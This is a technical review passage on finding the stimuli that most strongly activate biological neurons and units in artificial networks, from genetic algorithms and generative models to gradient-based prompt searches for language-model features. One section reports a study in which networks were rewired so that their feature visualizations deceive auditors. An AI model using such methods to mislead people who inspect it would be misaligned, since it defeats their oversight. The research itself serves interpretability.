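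Genetic algorithms reduce both problems by working with many stimuli at once. The experimenter first shows a varied set and records the response to each stimulus. In the version DiMattina and Zhang describe, a stimulus's chance of surviving is proportional to the firing rate it evokes, so one that evokes 40 spikes per second is four times as likely to survive as one that evokes 10. The algorithm then mixes the survivors' parameters, adds random mutations and shows the next generation. Mixing can combine the effective left side of one shape with the effective right side of another. A search that changes a single stimulus in small steps might never reach that combination.

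An early study of this kind varied four parameters of amplitude-modulated tones to find the preferred sounds of neurons in the auditory midbrain, and its results agreed with ordinary tuning curves. Connor and colleagues then applied the method to flat shapes in V4 and three-dimensional shapes in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a later area involved in recognizing objects. Most possible three-dimensional shapes don't drive a given IT neuron at all, yet separate searches on the same neuron gave consistent results. The searches also covered enough shapes for the group to fit models that predicted responses to new ones.

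### Evolving images with a generator

Connor's group had to decide in advance how to describe a shape. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, handed that job to an image generator, a network trained on more than a million photographs that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a color image. If z is the list and G the generator, the search becomes

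$$z^* = \arg\max_{z} f(G(z))$$

and the allowed set is whatever images G can produce.

The recordings came from IT neurons in six macaques. Each search began with 40 images based on random gray textures. The monkey saw each image for 100 milliseconds, and the image's score was the number of spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared, minus the background rate. The codes for the ten highest-scoring images passed unchanged to the next generation, along with 30 new codes made by mutation and recombination. A search ran for up to 250 generations, or 10,000 presentations, and took one to three hours.

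The response to the evolving images changed significantly in 45 of 46 searches, and the average increase for each monkey ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second. A fixed set of reference images, mixed in throughout, drew stable or slightly weaker responses, so the increase did not come from the neurons becoming more active in general. The best evolved image drew a significantly stronger response than the best reference image in 24 searches, and a significantly weaker one in 1. The other 21 searches showed no significant difference.

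The images evolved for one neuron repeatedly showed a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, the same neuron responded most to the faces and torsos of monkeys. The evolved images were similar but not identical from day to day, and Ponce and colleagues doubt that a neuron needs to have a single best stimulus. Some of the variation could come from a ridge of different images that excite the neuron about equally, although noise in the responses and the algorithm's random choices would also cause variation.

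The method does not need a network's weights, but artificial units are a useful check on it. For most of the units that Ponce and colleagues tested in a version of AlexNet, the evolved image activated the unit more strongly than any of over 1.4 million photographs. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) evaluated the method more systematically on artificial units, because doing this in animals would have taken an impractical amount of recording.

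#### Two generators, two answers

The generator defines the allowed set, so a search may fail because the generator can't easily produce what the neuron prefers. To test this, Wang and Ponce ran simultaneous searches on the same recording site with the texture and object generators from their 2026 study. The texture generator, the same kind used in the 2019 experiments, rarely makes complete objects. The object generator was BigGAN. Each search drew new codes at random from a distribution, which it repeatedly moved and reshaped toward the codes that scored best.

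The table shows how many of the 154 paired searches significantly raised the firing rate. PIT is the posterior part of the inferotemporal cortex.

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

An experimenter using only the object generator could easily have concluded that V1 neurons have no preferred stimulus. In PIT, the object and texture generators often produced very different pictures that drove a site equally well. For one site, the texture search produced a brown curved surface, and the object search produced a birdlike creature on grass, with a similar curve in its neck.

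Wang and Ponce conclude that the neurons respond to local patterns that both pictures share. The examples are convincing, but the average effect is small. On one measure of image similarity, pairs from the same site scored 0.41 and pairs from different sites scored 0.40. The difference was statistically significant, but some neurons may still respond to two unrelated things.

In artificial networks, by contrast, the texture generator produced higher activations at every layer, including the final layer that classifies objects. A search on an artificial unit may therefore rank generators differently from a search on a neuron.

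### Gradient ascent on a digital twin

The searches above use recording time at every step. With a digital twin, a model that predicts the neurons' responses, the experimenter can search on a computer and then check the result in the animal. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, did this for V1 in five mice. On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times, while a microscope recorded the activity of over 2,000 neurons. Overnight, the team trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. Its accuracy was 78% of the maximum that the neurons' variability allowed.

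To build an image for a neuron, they started from random noise, computed the gradient of the predicted response with respect to every pixel, added it to the image and repeated. They averaged the gradient over four separately trained networks and blurred the image after each step, reducing the blur as the search went on. They called the results most exciting inputs, or MEIs. They matched all images in brightness and contrast, then showed the MEIs to the same neurons over the following days.

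Many of the MEIs had corners, checkerboards or curved strokes instead of the small set of soft-edged stripes called a Gabor patch, which is the textbook preferred stimulus for V1 neurons. The table shows how often a neuron responded more to its MEI than to another image chosen for it. The first comparison covers all five mice and the others cover one.

| Compared with | MEI drew the stronger response | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
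|---|---|---|---|
| Best image from a linear model | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural image, cropped to the MEI's area | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| Best natural image, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

This is good evidence that the twin had learned something real about the neurons, since nobody had shown the neurons anything like the MEIs before. It is weaker evidence about V1 as a whole, because Walker and colleagues started with neurons that both models predicted fairly well and chose those for which the convolutional network had the largest advantage over the linear model. Those neurons are the most likely to prefer something other than stripes.

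They also found that the best of 5,000 new photographs, cropped to the right area, closely resembled the MEI. In the model, however, only 1.6% of the cropped photographs produced more than half the activation of the MEI. A top-activating example can therefore be close to the preferred stimulus, provided the experimenter knows which part of it to look at.

In the same year, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a similar approach in macaque V4. In a short version from 2018, they described one of their aims as "stretching" a site's firing rate beyond its natural maximum, and the 2019 paper reports that the synthetic images did this. The images also gave the team partly independent control over many sites at once, although they describe the method as "not yet perfect".

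A twin can also bias the images it produces. Willeke and colleagues, in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, built MEIs for more than 1,200 V4 neurons and found textures, curves and eye-like shapes. They sorted the images into groups that resembled the features of artificial vision networks. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* objected that the twin was itself built on such a network, ResNet-50, so some of the resemblance may come from the model. The test in the animal, which covered 55 neurons, can show that an image drives a neuron well, but it can't rule out that a twin built on a different network would have produced an equally effective image that looked quite different.

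### Feature visualization

For an artificial unit, the experimenter can run gradient ascent on the network itself rather than on a digital twin. Erhan and colleagues introduced this method, feature visualization, in 2009. It suits images better than text, which requires other kinds of search.

Plain gradient ascent tends to produce images that look like colored noise to a person, even though they activate the unit strongly. Researchers therefore change the objective, for example to

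$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; E_\tau\big[f(\tau(x))\big] - \lambda R(x)$$

The average is over small random transformations τ, such as shifts and rotations, so an image scores well only if it still activates the unit after small movements. The regularizer R penalizes unwanted properties such as very fine detail, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) lists other common techniques. One is to describe the image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels, which makes it easier for the search to change large shapes. Another is to separate the color channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs. A third is to begin with coarse structure and add fine detail later. The most widely used method is from a 2017 article by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert.

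#### Do the images help people?

For years nobody had measured whether people could use feature visualizations to predict what a hidden unit would do, though many published ones looked easy to interpret. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. With synthetic references made using the 2017 recipe, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs as references, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers were almost four seconds faster.

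Borowski and colleagues meant the photographs to be a simple baseline. The photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too, but the team chose natural test images because people usually want to know how a network handles them. The task was also easy, since one test photograph came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom. People could tell these extremes apart, but the task did not test whether they could predict a moderate activation. Experts did no better than beginners.

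Supporters of feature visualization had good reason to expect an advantage on a different task. If a unit's top photographs all show dogs, the unit might respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. An image built from scratch should contain only what activates the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by making two versions of a photograph, each with a different square patch covered, and asking participants which version activated the unit more.

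The study recruited 323 people online. Those who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, probably because they could guess that covering the main object matters more. Synthetic references raised this to about 67%, but photographs, blurred photographs, and a mixture of synthetic images and photographs did equally well. These two experiments tested one method for synthesizing images on one old network, and later methods may do better. Still, the results weaken the claim that synthetic images are especially good at isolating causes.

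#### Do the images take the same path through the network?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a visualization could be completely wrong about a unit. They built a small circuit with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images generated during visualization. For photographs, the circuit passes on the response of the original unit, for example, a feather detector. For visualizations, it passes on the response of a different unit, such as a donut detector. The visualization then shows a donut, although the unit still responds to feathers in photographs. When they applied this method to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

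The second method added units that stay inactive on the entire training set and become active only at the very high activations that optimization reaches. With these units added, all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 had nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy did not change. A company could in principle use such methods to hide something from an outside auditor.

They also tested an unaltered network. If a visualization for the class "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat. For every layer of InceptionV1, they compared the activations caused by class visualizations with those caused by photographs. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs from the same class score 1 and two from different classes score 0. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the score was close to 0, so the activations for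 a photograph of a cat were about as similar to those for a visualization of a cat as to those for a photograph of an airplane. The score rose only in the last third.

Parts of this criticism have reasonable replies. Geirhos and colleagues concede that an adversary who rewires the network may rarely be a plausible threat. Olah and his coauthors had already written in 2017 that feature visualization would never be enough by itself, and his later work recommends using it with examples from the dataset. The path test covers only units in the last layer, so it doesn't show how badly visualizations of simpler features do. Some difference in the early layers is also expected, because a visualization lacks the lighting and backgrounds of a photograph.

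The middle layers are harder to explain away because researchers describe them as detecting parts of objects, so a good picture of a cat should activate the units for cat parts. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. That seems right to me on the evidence so far, especially since knowing what activates a unit most leaves most of its response function undetermined.

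### What an image prior adds and hides

Bladon and Bent applied feature visualization to TRIBE v2, a model that predicts a person's fMRI signal (a measure of blood oxygen that follows brain activity) at about 20,000 points on the cortex. For a chosen brain region, they maximized

$$\text{mean prediction in the region} - \text{mean prediction elsewhere} - 0.001\,\lVert S\rVert^2$$

where S is the list of wave strengths that makes up the image. They subtracted the activity elsewhere because the predictions for nearby regions are correlated, and without that term an image tends to drive many regions at once.

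The images for V1 had small oriented edges, and those for V4 had larger curves. Images for the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, had eyes, noses and jaws. The best of these had a predicted activation of 0.34, about four times the 0.08 for a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent compared it with only one photograph, and nobody has shown the image to a person in a scanner. An image so unlike the model's training videos may exploit an error in the model. Walker and colleagues tested for this in their own work by showing their synthesized images to the mice. In the figure that compares the regions, Bladon and Bent also replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face the method had produced.

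Bladon and Bent avoided image generators because a generator acts as a prior, a built-in preference for some images over others. A face in the result might come from the generator instead of the brain model. Their own method still used regularizers, which are milder priors. It penalized strong waves, used only shades of gray and left out the finest detail. When they allowed color, the search added a fine pink and teal texture to the face, which the grayscale version had hidden.

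A small calculation shows how a prior can hide something that a unit responds to. Let a be the strength of a face-like outline and h the strength of a fine texture, and let the unit's response be a + 2h, so that it is twice as sensitive to the texture. Now suppose the regularizer penalizes texture 100 times as heavily as outline:

$$\max_{a,h}\; a + 2h - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a^2 + 100h^2\right)$$

The solution is a = 1 and h = 0.02. The image shows a clear face with almost no texture, so an experimenter would probably label the unit a face detector. With equal penalties, the solution is a = 1 and h = 2, and texture dominates the image.

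Searching without a prior may produce an image that activates the unit but means nothing to a person. A strong prior makes the image readable but leaves out anything the prior makes unlikely, even if the unit responds to it strongly. Searching with two different priors, as Wang and Ponce did, helps separate the unit's preferences from the generator's biases. However, both of their generators were trained on ImageNet, so a pattern that appears in both results could still come partly from those shared photographs.

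## Searching for the text that drives a language-model feature

Gradient ascent works on images because a slightly changed image is still an image, but a small step from one token's embedding almost never reaches another token's embedding. One workaround is to search over blends of tokens and convert the result to text at the end. *Readout Representation* (2025) does this to find an input that reproduces a given set of activations. The method gives each token in the vocabulary a score at every position, adjusts the scores by gradient descent, then picks the highest-scoring token for each position.

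Replacing an optimized blend of token embeddings with a real token can remove the high response that the search found. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a unit's response to an embedding is 4x₁x₂. An equal blend of the tokens gives a response of 1, the highest of any blend, but either token alone gives 0. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) cites a 2018 attempt on BERT that ran into this problem. The paper's own method searches among real tokens and uses the gradient only to choose which ones to try.

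### Ranking token swaps with a gradient

Let e be the one-hot vector for one position in the prompt, the list of zeros with a single 1 that marks its token. Multiplying e by the embedding matrix picks out the embedding of the chosen token. The multiplication also works for fractional entries, even though no text corresponds to them, so backpropagation can compute how the response f would change with each entry. The estimated effect of replacing token a with token b is

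$$f(\text{new}) - f(\text{old}) \approx (w_b - w_a)\cdot\nabla_x f$$

where w_a and w_b are the two embeddings and ∇_x f is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. For a prompt of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, one run of backpropagation ranks about 2.56 million swaps. If the target is a latent that is currently off, its ReLU makes the gradient zero, so the search has to use the value before the ReLU.

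The ranking is only a first-order guess because it assumes that the slope at the current token stays the same all the way to the new one, which may be far away. Let s run from 0 at the current token to 1 at the new one. If the response changes by s − 3s² along the way, the gradient predicts a gain of 1, but the swap lowers the response by 2. If it changes by −0.5s + 2s², the gradient predicts a loss of 0.5, but the swap raises the response by 1.5.

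Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 for research on adversarial prompts, therefore tests candidate token swaps on the model before choosing one. It starts from a random prompt and shortlists the highest-ranked tokens, often 512, at each position. It then draws some swaps at random from the shortlists, runs each changed prompt through the model, keeps the best and repeats.

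In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested the gradient's ranking of token swaps on 50 latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They drew swaps from the 1,024 highest-ranked tokens and noted which ones raised the activation. Within that shortlist, higher-ranked tokens were only slightly more likely to raise it, though the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. When they drew replacements from the language model's own predictions instead, the gradient had ranked many of the helpful tokens near the bottom, mostly punctuation and formatting. The gradient is better than choosing tokens at random, but it misses many good swaps.

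### Trading activation against fluency

GCG usually produces gibberish, because nothing in its objective favors ordinary text. Thompson and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text and called the result Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). For a prompt t of n tokens, it maximizes

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. The average of −ln p is the cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text. The weight λ sets how much activation the search will give up for fluency.

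The best λ differs from feature to feature, so EPO uses several at once. Thompson and colleagues kept eight prompts of 12 tokens, each for a different λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, the algorithm made 32 variants of each prompt by changing one token, then kept the variant from the whole pool that scored highest for each λ. Every 30 rounds, it discarded all but one prompt and rebuilt the set from that one, which helped it escape from local maxima. After 300 rounds, it returned the Pareto frontier, the set of prompts for which it had found no alternative that was both more fluent and more strongly activating.

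Two prompts for a neuron in Pythia 12B show the tradeoff between activation and cross-entropy. A readable phrase ending in "so for example" had an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 32 per token. The other prompt, which contained garbled text before the word "example", had an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16, or about 1 in 3,500 per token. The garbled prompt has the higher L only when λ is below 0.6. Passages of 12 tokens from the Pile had an average cross-entropy of 3.7, and Thompson and colleagues treated anything below 6 as reasonably ordinary text.

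The search also found that this neuron responds to the Spanish "ejemplo", to the misspelling "exmaple" and to combinations such as "example f.ie." An experimenter might read a lot of text before finding the last of these. But the neuron is polysemantic. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5, and a search for the maximum would have missed those responses.

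For another neuron, in layer 3, the search found prompts that produced stronger activation than the best corpus example, but they revealed little about what the neuron responds to. The strongest prompts contained component words such as "modules", numbered list items and the word "depending", with no obvious connection between them.

### Tests on SAE latents

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested EPO on sparse autoencoder latents. Their benchmark has 205 latents from two models, and the detailed results cover the 102 from Gemma 2 2B. They chose latents that differ in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or longer stretches of text.

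They also tried two ways of changing several tokens at once, which a search by single swaps can't do. In the first, GPT-4o periodically rewrote the prompts that EPO had found. In the second, called inpainting, they froze the tokens with the highest activations and a random selection of others, and a second language model filled in the rest.

Graham and colleagues compared only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Standard EPO produced a higher activation than the top corpus examples for about 95% of latents, and the inpainting version did so for 97%. GPT-4o alone, guided by the corpus examples and an automatic label, did so for only 17%. But the upper limit of 9 allows a typical token probability of about 1 in 8,100, so some of the texts that outperformed the corpus examples were probably far from natural.

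EPO's texts averaged 3.1 times the corpus maximum activation, but this figure is less reliable than the win rates. One corpus example scored 35 on the same scale, although none should score above 1, so the scaling must have gone wrong for at least one latent.

Some results corrected misleading descriptions of latents. One latent's top examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but EPO's prompts about famous people from the past produced higher activations. Another latent's automatic label misled GPT-4o, while EPO's prompts showed that the latent responded mostly to the number "1".

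#### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Their method, ADAPT, begins with a beam search, which builds prompts by adding likely tokens and keeping the most activating versions. It then improves these prompts by swapping tokens, with some swaps ranked by gradient and others drawn from the language model's predictions. Three groups of prompts develop separately so one early success doesn't take over the search.

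ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of latents, EPO on 78.6%, and BEAST (a beam search without gradients) on 84.0%. GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The two often failed on different latents, which helps explain why a combination worked better than either.

The results for the older methods seem to contradict ContextBench, where EPO beat GCG on 92% of latents. Here GCG beat EPO on 63%. The main reason is probably that Graham and colleagues excluded text outside their fluency range, which ruled out most of GCG's output, while Cardoso and colleagues scored activation alone. GCG also had six independent prompts in their test, whereas EPO's variations were often similar to each other. Each run of every method took only about 80 seconds, so the ranking might change in longer searches.

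#### Identical starts and different endings

These searches have many local maxima. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "example" neuron, starting from different random prompts, and the highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. An experimenter who ran it only once could have concluded that the neuron barely responds to anything.

GCG draws its swaps at random, so even runs from the same starting prompt can give different results. Cardoso and colleagues ran it on 50 latents, most of them difficult, three times from each of two starting prompts. The gap between the best and worst of three runs was typically 20% of the latent's corpus maximum. Starting from a prompt written by a language model led to a higher activation than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

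#### Does fluency make the result clearer?

When Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG, larger penalties lowered the activation across the whole set of latents. They found no support for Thompson and colleagues' expectation that a penalty would make prompts easier to understand, or for the idea that it would steer the search away from poor local maxima.

Three raters, including one of the study's authors, scored the clarity of prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples). A moderate penalty did not significantly change GCG's ratings. For GCG without a penalty, activation and clarity had a correlation of 0.645, so activation accounted for about 42% of the variation in the ratings. Prompts that activated a latent more strongly than any corpus example were nearly always clear. ADAPT's prompts had significantly higher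 ratings than GCG's.

This is good evidence that high activation often comes with a recognizable pattern, even in gibberish, but weaker evidence that people could discover the pattern from the prompts, because the raters had already seen each latent's explanation and top corpus examples. Someone who knows that a latent responds to magnets can easily spot "magnetism" in a jumble of tokens. The image experiments by Borowski and colleagues were more demanding because participants had to predict a unit's response. ADAPT also applies a fluency penalty late in its search, so the result for GCG doesn't rule out fluency as a reason for ADAPT's better ratings.

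### Optimized text and corpus text

#### Cost

Each latent needs its own search, while one pass through a corpus can cover thousands of latents. At 80 seconds per latent, searching for all 16,384 latents in a dictionary would take about 15 days on one graphics processor.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports processor times for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Scanning ten million tokens took roughly 54 minutes in total, while a search took about 4.6 minutes per direction with GCG and 15.5 minutes with EPO. At those rates, GCG takes less processor time than the scan for up to 11 directions, and EPO for up to three.

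In the same study, De Schamphelaere and colleagues offer a faster alternative. They trained a language model, the MAEM (Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel), to take a direction as input and write text that activates it. They first trained it on pairs of directions and texts, then used reinforcement learning to reward text whose activations pointed in the requested direction. An experimenter can check every text by running it through the original model.

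In one test, the target was the model's entire activation vector at some token of an unseen document. The table shows how closely each method matched 64 such targets, where a score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

| Method | Match | Processor seconds per target |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.39 | 275 |
| EPO | 0.40 | 932 |
| Corpus search, ten million tokens | 0.56 | 6.3, with 512 targets sharing the scan |
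| MAEM, best of 8 texts | 0.81 | 3.4 for 64 texts |

These figures don't include the MAEM's training. The low scores for GCG and EPO may not carry over to latents, because matching a whole activation vector, which reflects everything the model represents at that token, is harder than activating one latent. In an earlier trial by the same team, with different features and an earlier MAEM, GCG did better than the MAEM.

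#### Coverage

A search can find text that a corpus doesn't contain, which is how EPO found "example f.ie." But it tends to return variations on one theme. To measure how this affects labels, De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe 512 latents using either MAEM texts or top corpus passages. They then used each description to predict which new passages would activate the latent. Descriptions based on corpus passages identified 71% of the activating passages, compared with 38% for those based on MAEM texts. But the MAEM descriptions correctly rejected 99% of the non-activating passages, compared with 91% for the corpus descriptions.

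One latent responds to reports of scientific findings. Nearly all of its strongest MAEM texts described an analysis that had identified dozens of known compounds or genes, so the label based on them was too narrow. The corpus passages also covered disease genes and a cancer drug. The test passages came from a corpus, which favors labels based on corpus text, but the gap between the two kinds of label is large and appeared for both weak and strong activations.

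MAEM texts did better than corpus passages when the task was only to recognize a concept. For 334 directions built from texts about known concepts, a language model picked the right concept out of ten for 96% of directions when given MAEM texts and 61% when given corpus passages. A few typical examples are enough to recognize a concept, but predicting every passage that activates a latent requires examples of its full range.

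#### Properties that occur together

Cardoso and colleagues list separating correlated properties as an advantage of optimized text, but they don't test it. In the earlier example of the French recipes, if the latent responds only to French, a recipe and a legal text in French activate it equally, so the search may end at either one. If the search returns strongly activating French text that doesn't mention food, then food isn't necessary for activation. If it returns a recipe, the food may be necessary or incidental.

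A fluency penalty can make the second outcome more likely. If French and cooking usually appeared together in the language model's training text, the model will assign higher probability to French recipes than to French legal text, and the penalty will favor the recipes. The experimenter can counteract this by changing the objective, for instance by subtracting the activation of a latent known to respond to cooking. Cardoso and colleagues showed that a search can handle two latents at once, although they added the activations instead of subtracting one. For one latent that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, ADAPT produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet".

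### Where the search fails

The gradient provides little guidance when a latent responds to one rare token. The latent's value may hardly change until that exact token appears, and a shortlist of 512 covers only 0.2% of a vocabulary of 256,000. As with random prompts, running every token through the model once is simpler. Words made of two tokens are harder to find, because changing either half alone makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation. Thompson and colleagues identify this as a common trap for EPO.

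The MAEM also fails more often on rare latents. For the rarest quarter of the 512 latents, at least one of eight texts activated the latent 62% of the time, compared with 97% or more for the other quarters. After 64 attempts, 6.5% of all the latents had still not been activated. A language model that was given corpus examples could activate latents on which the MAEM failed, so it was possible to write suitable text for them.

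Latents that depend on long contexts are also hard to study with short prompts. ADAPT's prompts had ten tokens and EPO's usually had about twelve, too few to contain several wrapped lines or a long document, so these searches could not have revealed how the character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to line width. Longer prompts would help, but a 100-token prompt has ten times as many possible swaps as a ten-token prompt, and each test takes longer. The MAEM can produce longer texts, but it failed on 29% of latents for lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of latents for topics.

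High activation can also come from text that nobody would write. Thompson and colleagues used evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO) to search for prompts that matched random directions in Pythia's activation space. With no limit on fluency, EPO found better matches than a scan of 100 million tokens. When they considered only EPO prompts fluent enough to have a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better, so much of EPO's advantage came from unnatural text.

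Superposition could let a prompt strongly activate a latent without containing the latent's own feature. Suppose the latent's direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the directions of ten other features. If a strange prompt activates all ten at a strength of 5, they contribute 10 × 0.2 × 5 = 10, as much as the latent would get from its own feature at a strength of 10. Ordinary text would rarely contain all ten features.

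To see which parts of a strange prompt matter, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements for each token and recorded how the latent's activation changed. If every replacement causes a large drop, the activation probably depends on that exact token. If only some do, a range of tokens can work in that position. If none has much effect, the experimenter can leave the token out of the label.

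## Invariance, suppression and the middle of the response range

Even a perfect search for the preferred stimulus finds only the top of a unit's response function. Suppose a passage of text has two properties, a for how far it concerns medicine and b for how far it concerns children, each between 0 and 1. Take two units with the response functions

$$f(a,b) = ab \qquad g(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

Both f and g reach their maximum of 1 on a passage about children's medicine, where a and b are 1. On a passage about heart surgery in adults, a is 1 and b is 0, so f is 0 and g is 0.5.

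A researcher who labels units from their top examples would call both f and g "pediatrics", which is right only for f. Suppose that one passage in a hundred concerns medicine, one in a hundred concerns children, and the two properties are independent and either fully present or absent. A million passages then include about 100 with both properties, so the top ten examples for each unit all have both. But g also responds at half strength to the roughly 19,800 passages with only one property. The researcher can tell the units apart only by looking at the middle of the response range or by testing passages with just one of the properties.

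### Holding the response constant

Sweeping one input at a time doesn't show how a unit combines its inputs either. Let s₁ and s₂ be the amplitudes of two tones, let φ be any function that rises with its input, and compare two cells:

$$f = \varphi(s_1+s_2) \qquad g = \varphi\!\left(\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}\right)$$

When only one tone plays, the two cells' responses, f and g, are equal at every volume. When both tones play at volume 0.6, f is φ(1.2) and g is about φ(0.85).

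*The iso-response method* (Gollisch and Herz, 2012) reviews experiments that separate such cells by holding the response fixed. The experimenter chooses a target response, such as 175 spikes per second, and looks for all the combinations of tones that produce it. On a plot with one axis per tone, these combinations form an iso-response contour. For a target of φ(1), the contour is the straight line s₁ + s₂ = 1 for f and an arc of the circle s₁² + s₂² = 1 for g. The shape of φ doesn't affect the contour, because equal responses mean equal inputs to φ. The contour therefore shows how the cell combines the tones, even when a threshold or saturation strongly distorts its output.

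To find a point on the contour, a computer starts both tones near silence and makes them louder in a fixed ratio until the cell's response reaches the target. It then changes the ratio and repeats the search. The sounds never need to be much louder than the target requires, so the cell is less likely to tire.

Gollisch and Herz used the method on locust cells that attach directly to the eardrum. These cells might have been driven by the summed amplitude of the tones, their energy (the sum of squares) or the average absolute pressure. The measured contours were ellipses, as the energy hypothesis predicts for an eardrum that is more sensitive to one tone than the other. A later experiment used pairs of clicks less than a millisecond apart. The contours were nearly straight at the shortest intervals and nearly circular at longer ones. The eardrum apparently adds up the pressure of clicks that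 are very close together before the cell squares the result, whereas the cell squares clicks further apart separately and then adds them.

In the salamander retina, the experimenters varied the brightness of each half of a cell's receptive field separately. The cells preferred dimming. Most had circular contours when both halves dimmed, but brightening one half instead had almost no effect. A smaller group had a notch in the contour, because these cells needed unusually little dimming when both halves dimmed equally. Both kinds of cell presumably respond most when the whole field goes dark, so their preferred stimuli would not have distinguished them.

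An experimenter could trace similar contours for an SAE latent by adding two feature directions, in varying amounts, to the model's activations at a layer before the SAE. If the directions were added at the SAE's own layer, a standard ReLU latent would have straight contours whatever the model does, because the encoder takes a weighted sum of the activations.

### Level sets of images

For stimuli with many dimensions, the contour becomes a level set, which contains every stimulus that produces the response c:

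$$\Omega_c = \{x : f(x) = c\}$$

Any change to an image that keeps it within the same level set is an invariance of the unit. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, studied level sets using images from a generator with 4,096 inputs. A level set in that space has 4,095 dimensions, too many to map, so they took a two-dimensional slice through the most effective image they had found for each site in macaque cortex. On the slice, the level sets are curves, like contour lines on a map.

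They compared 90 of these maps. Just below the peak, the level set was usually a single closed loop. In V1, the loop tended to break up or run off the edge of the map at levels not far below the peak. In posterior inferotemporal cortex, it more often stayed whole at much lower levels, as it would around one isolated peak.

One site in inferotemporal cortex responded most strongly to a round, reddish-pink object. Along the loop at 80% of the site's maximum response, the object passed through the whole circle of hues while its shape stayed about the same. The site also responded strongly to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast, so "red ball" would have been a poor label for it. Many other loops changed the images in ways that are hard to describe, so the invariances that are easy to name may be a small part of the total.

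In an artificial network, Wang and Ponce could search the whole image space. For 360 units of a ResNet50, they looked for images at a given response level, starting either from a known peak or from random points. In every layer, the random starts led to images further from the peak than any that the local search from the peak could reach, which suggests several separate peaks. However, a local search that got stuck partway along a single connected ridge would give the same result.

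#### Different images for the same neuron

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) looked for invariances without choosing a slice. They used a digital twin of mouse V1 to build 20 images for each neuron that differed from each other as much as possible. Each image had to produce at least 85% of the predicted response to the neuron's most exciting input (MEI). For a simulated simple cell, all 20 images were nearly the same. For a simulated complex cell, the images showed the same stripes in shifted positions, as theory predicts.

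Many real neurons had an invariance that neither model predicts. One part of the receptive field needed a fixed pattern, while the other accepted almost any piece of a particular texture. When Ding and colleagues showed the varied images to 500 neurons in eight mice, the responses averaged 75% of the response to the MEI, fairly close to the prediction. Images that were closer to the MEI in pixels than the varied images, but differed from it in random directions, drew only 55% of the response to the varied images. The neurons therefore tolerated specific changes rather than responding to anything near the MEI.

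They also tested the description by building images from it. Images with one fixed part and one texture part drew 86% of the response to the varied images, compared with 31% for images made entirely of texture. The main tests used neurons whose images were especially diverse, but a check on randomly chosen neurons gave similar results.

Top-activating examples would have shown much less of this. Ding and colleagues screened over 41 million natural image patches, but only 37% of neurons had more than 20 that reached the 85% level in the model. Those patches looked like the synthesized images but were less varied.

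### What makes a neuron fire least

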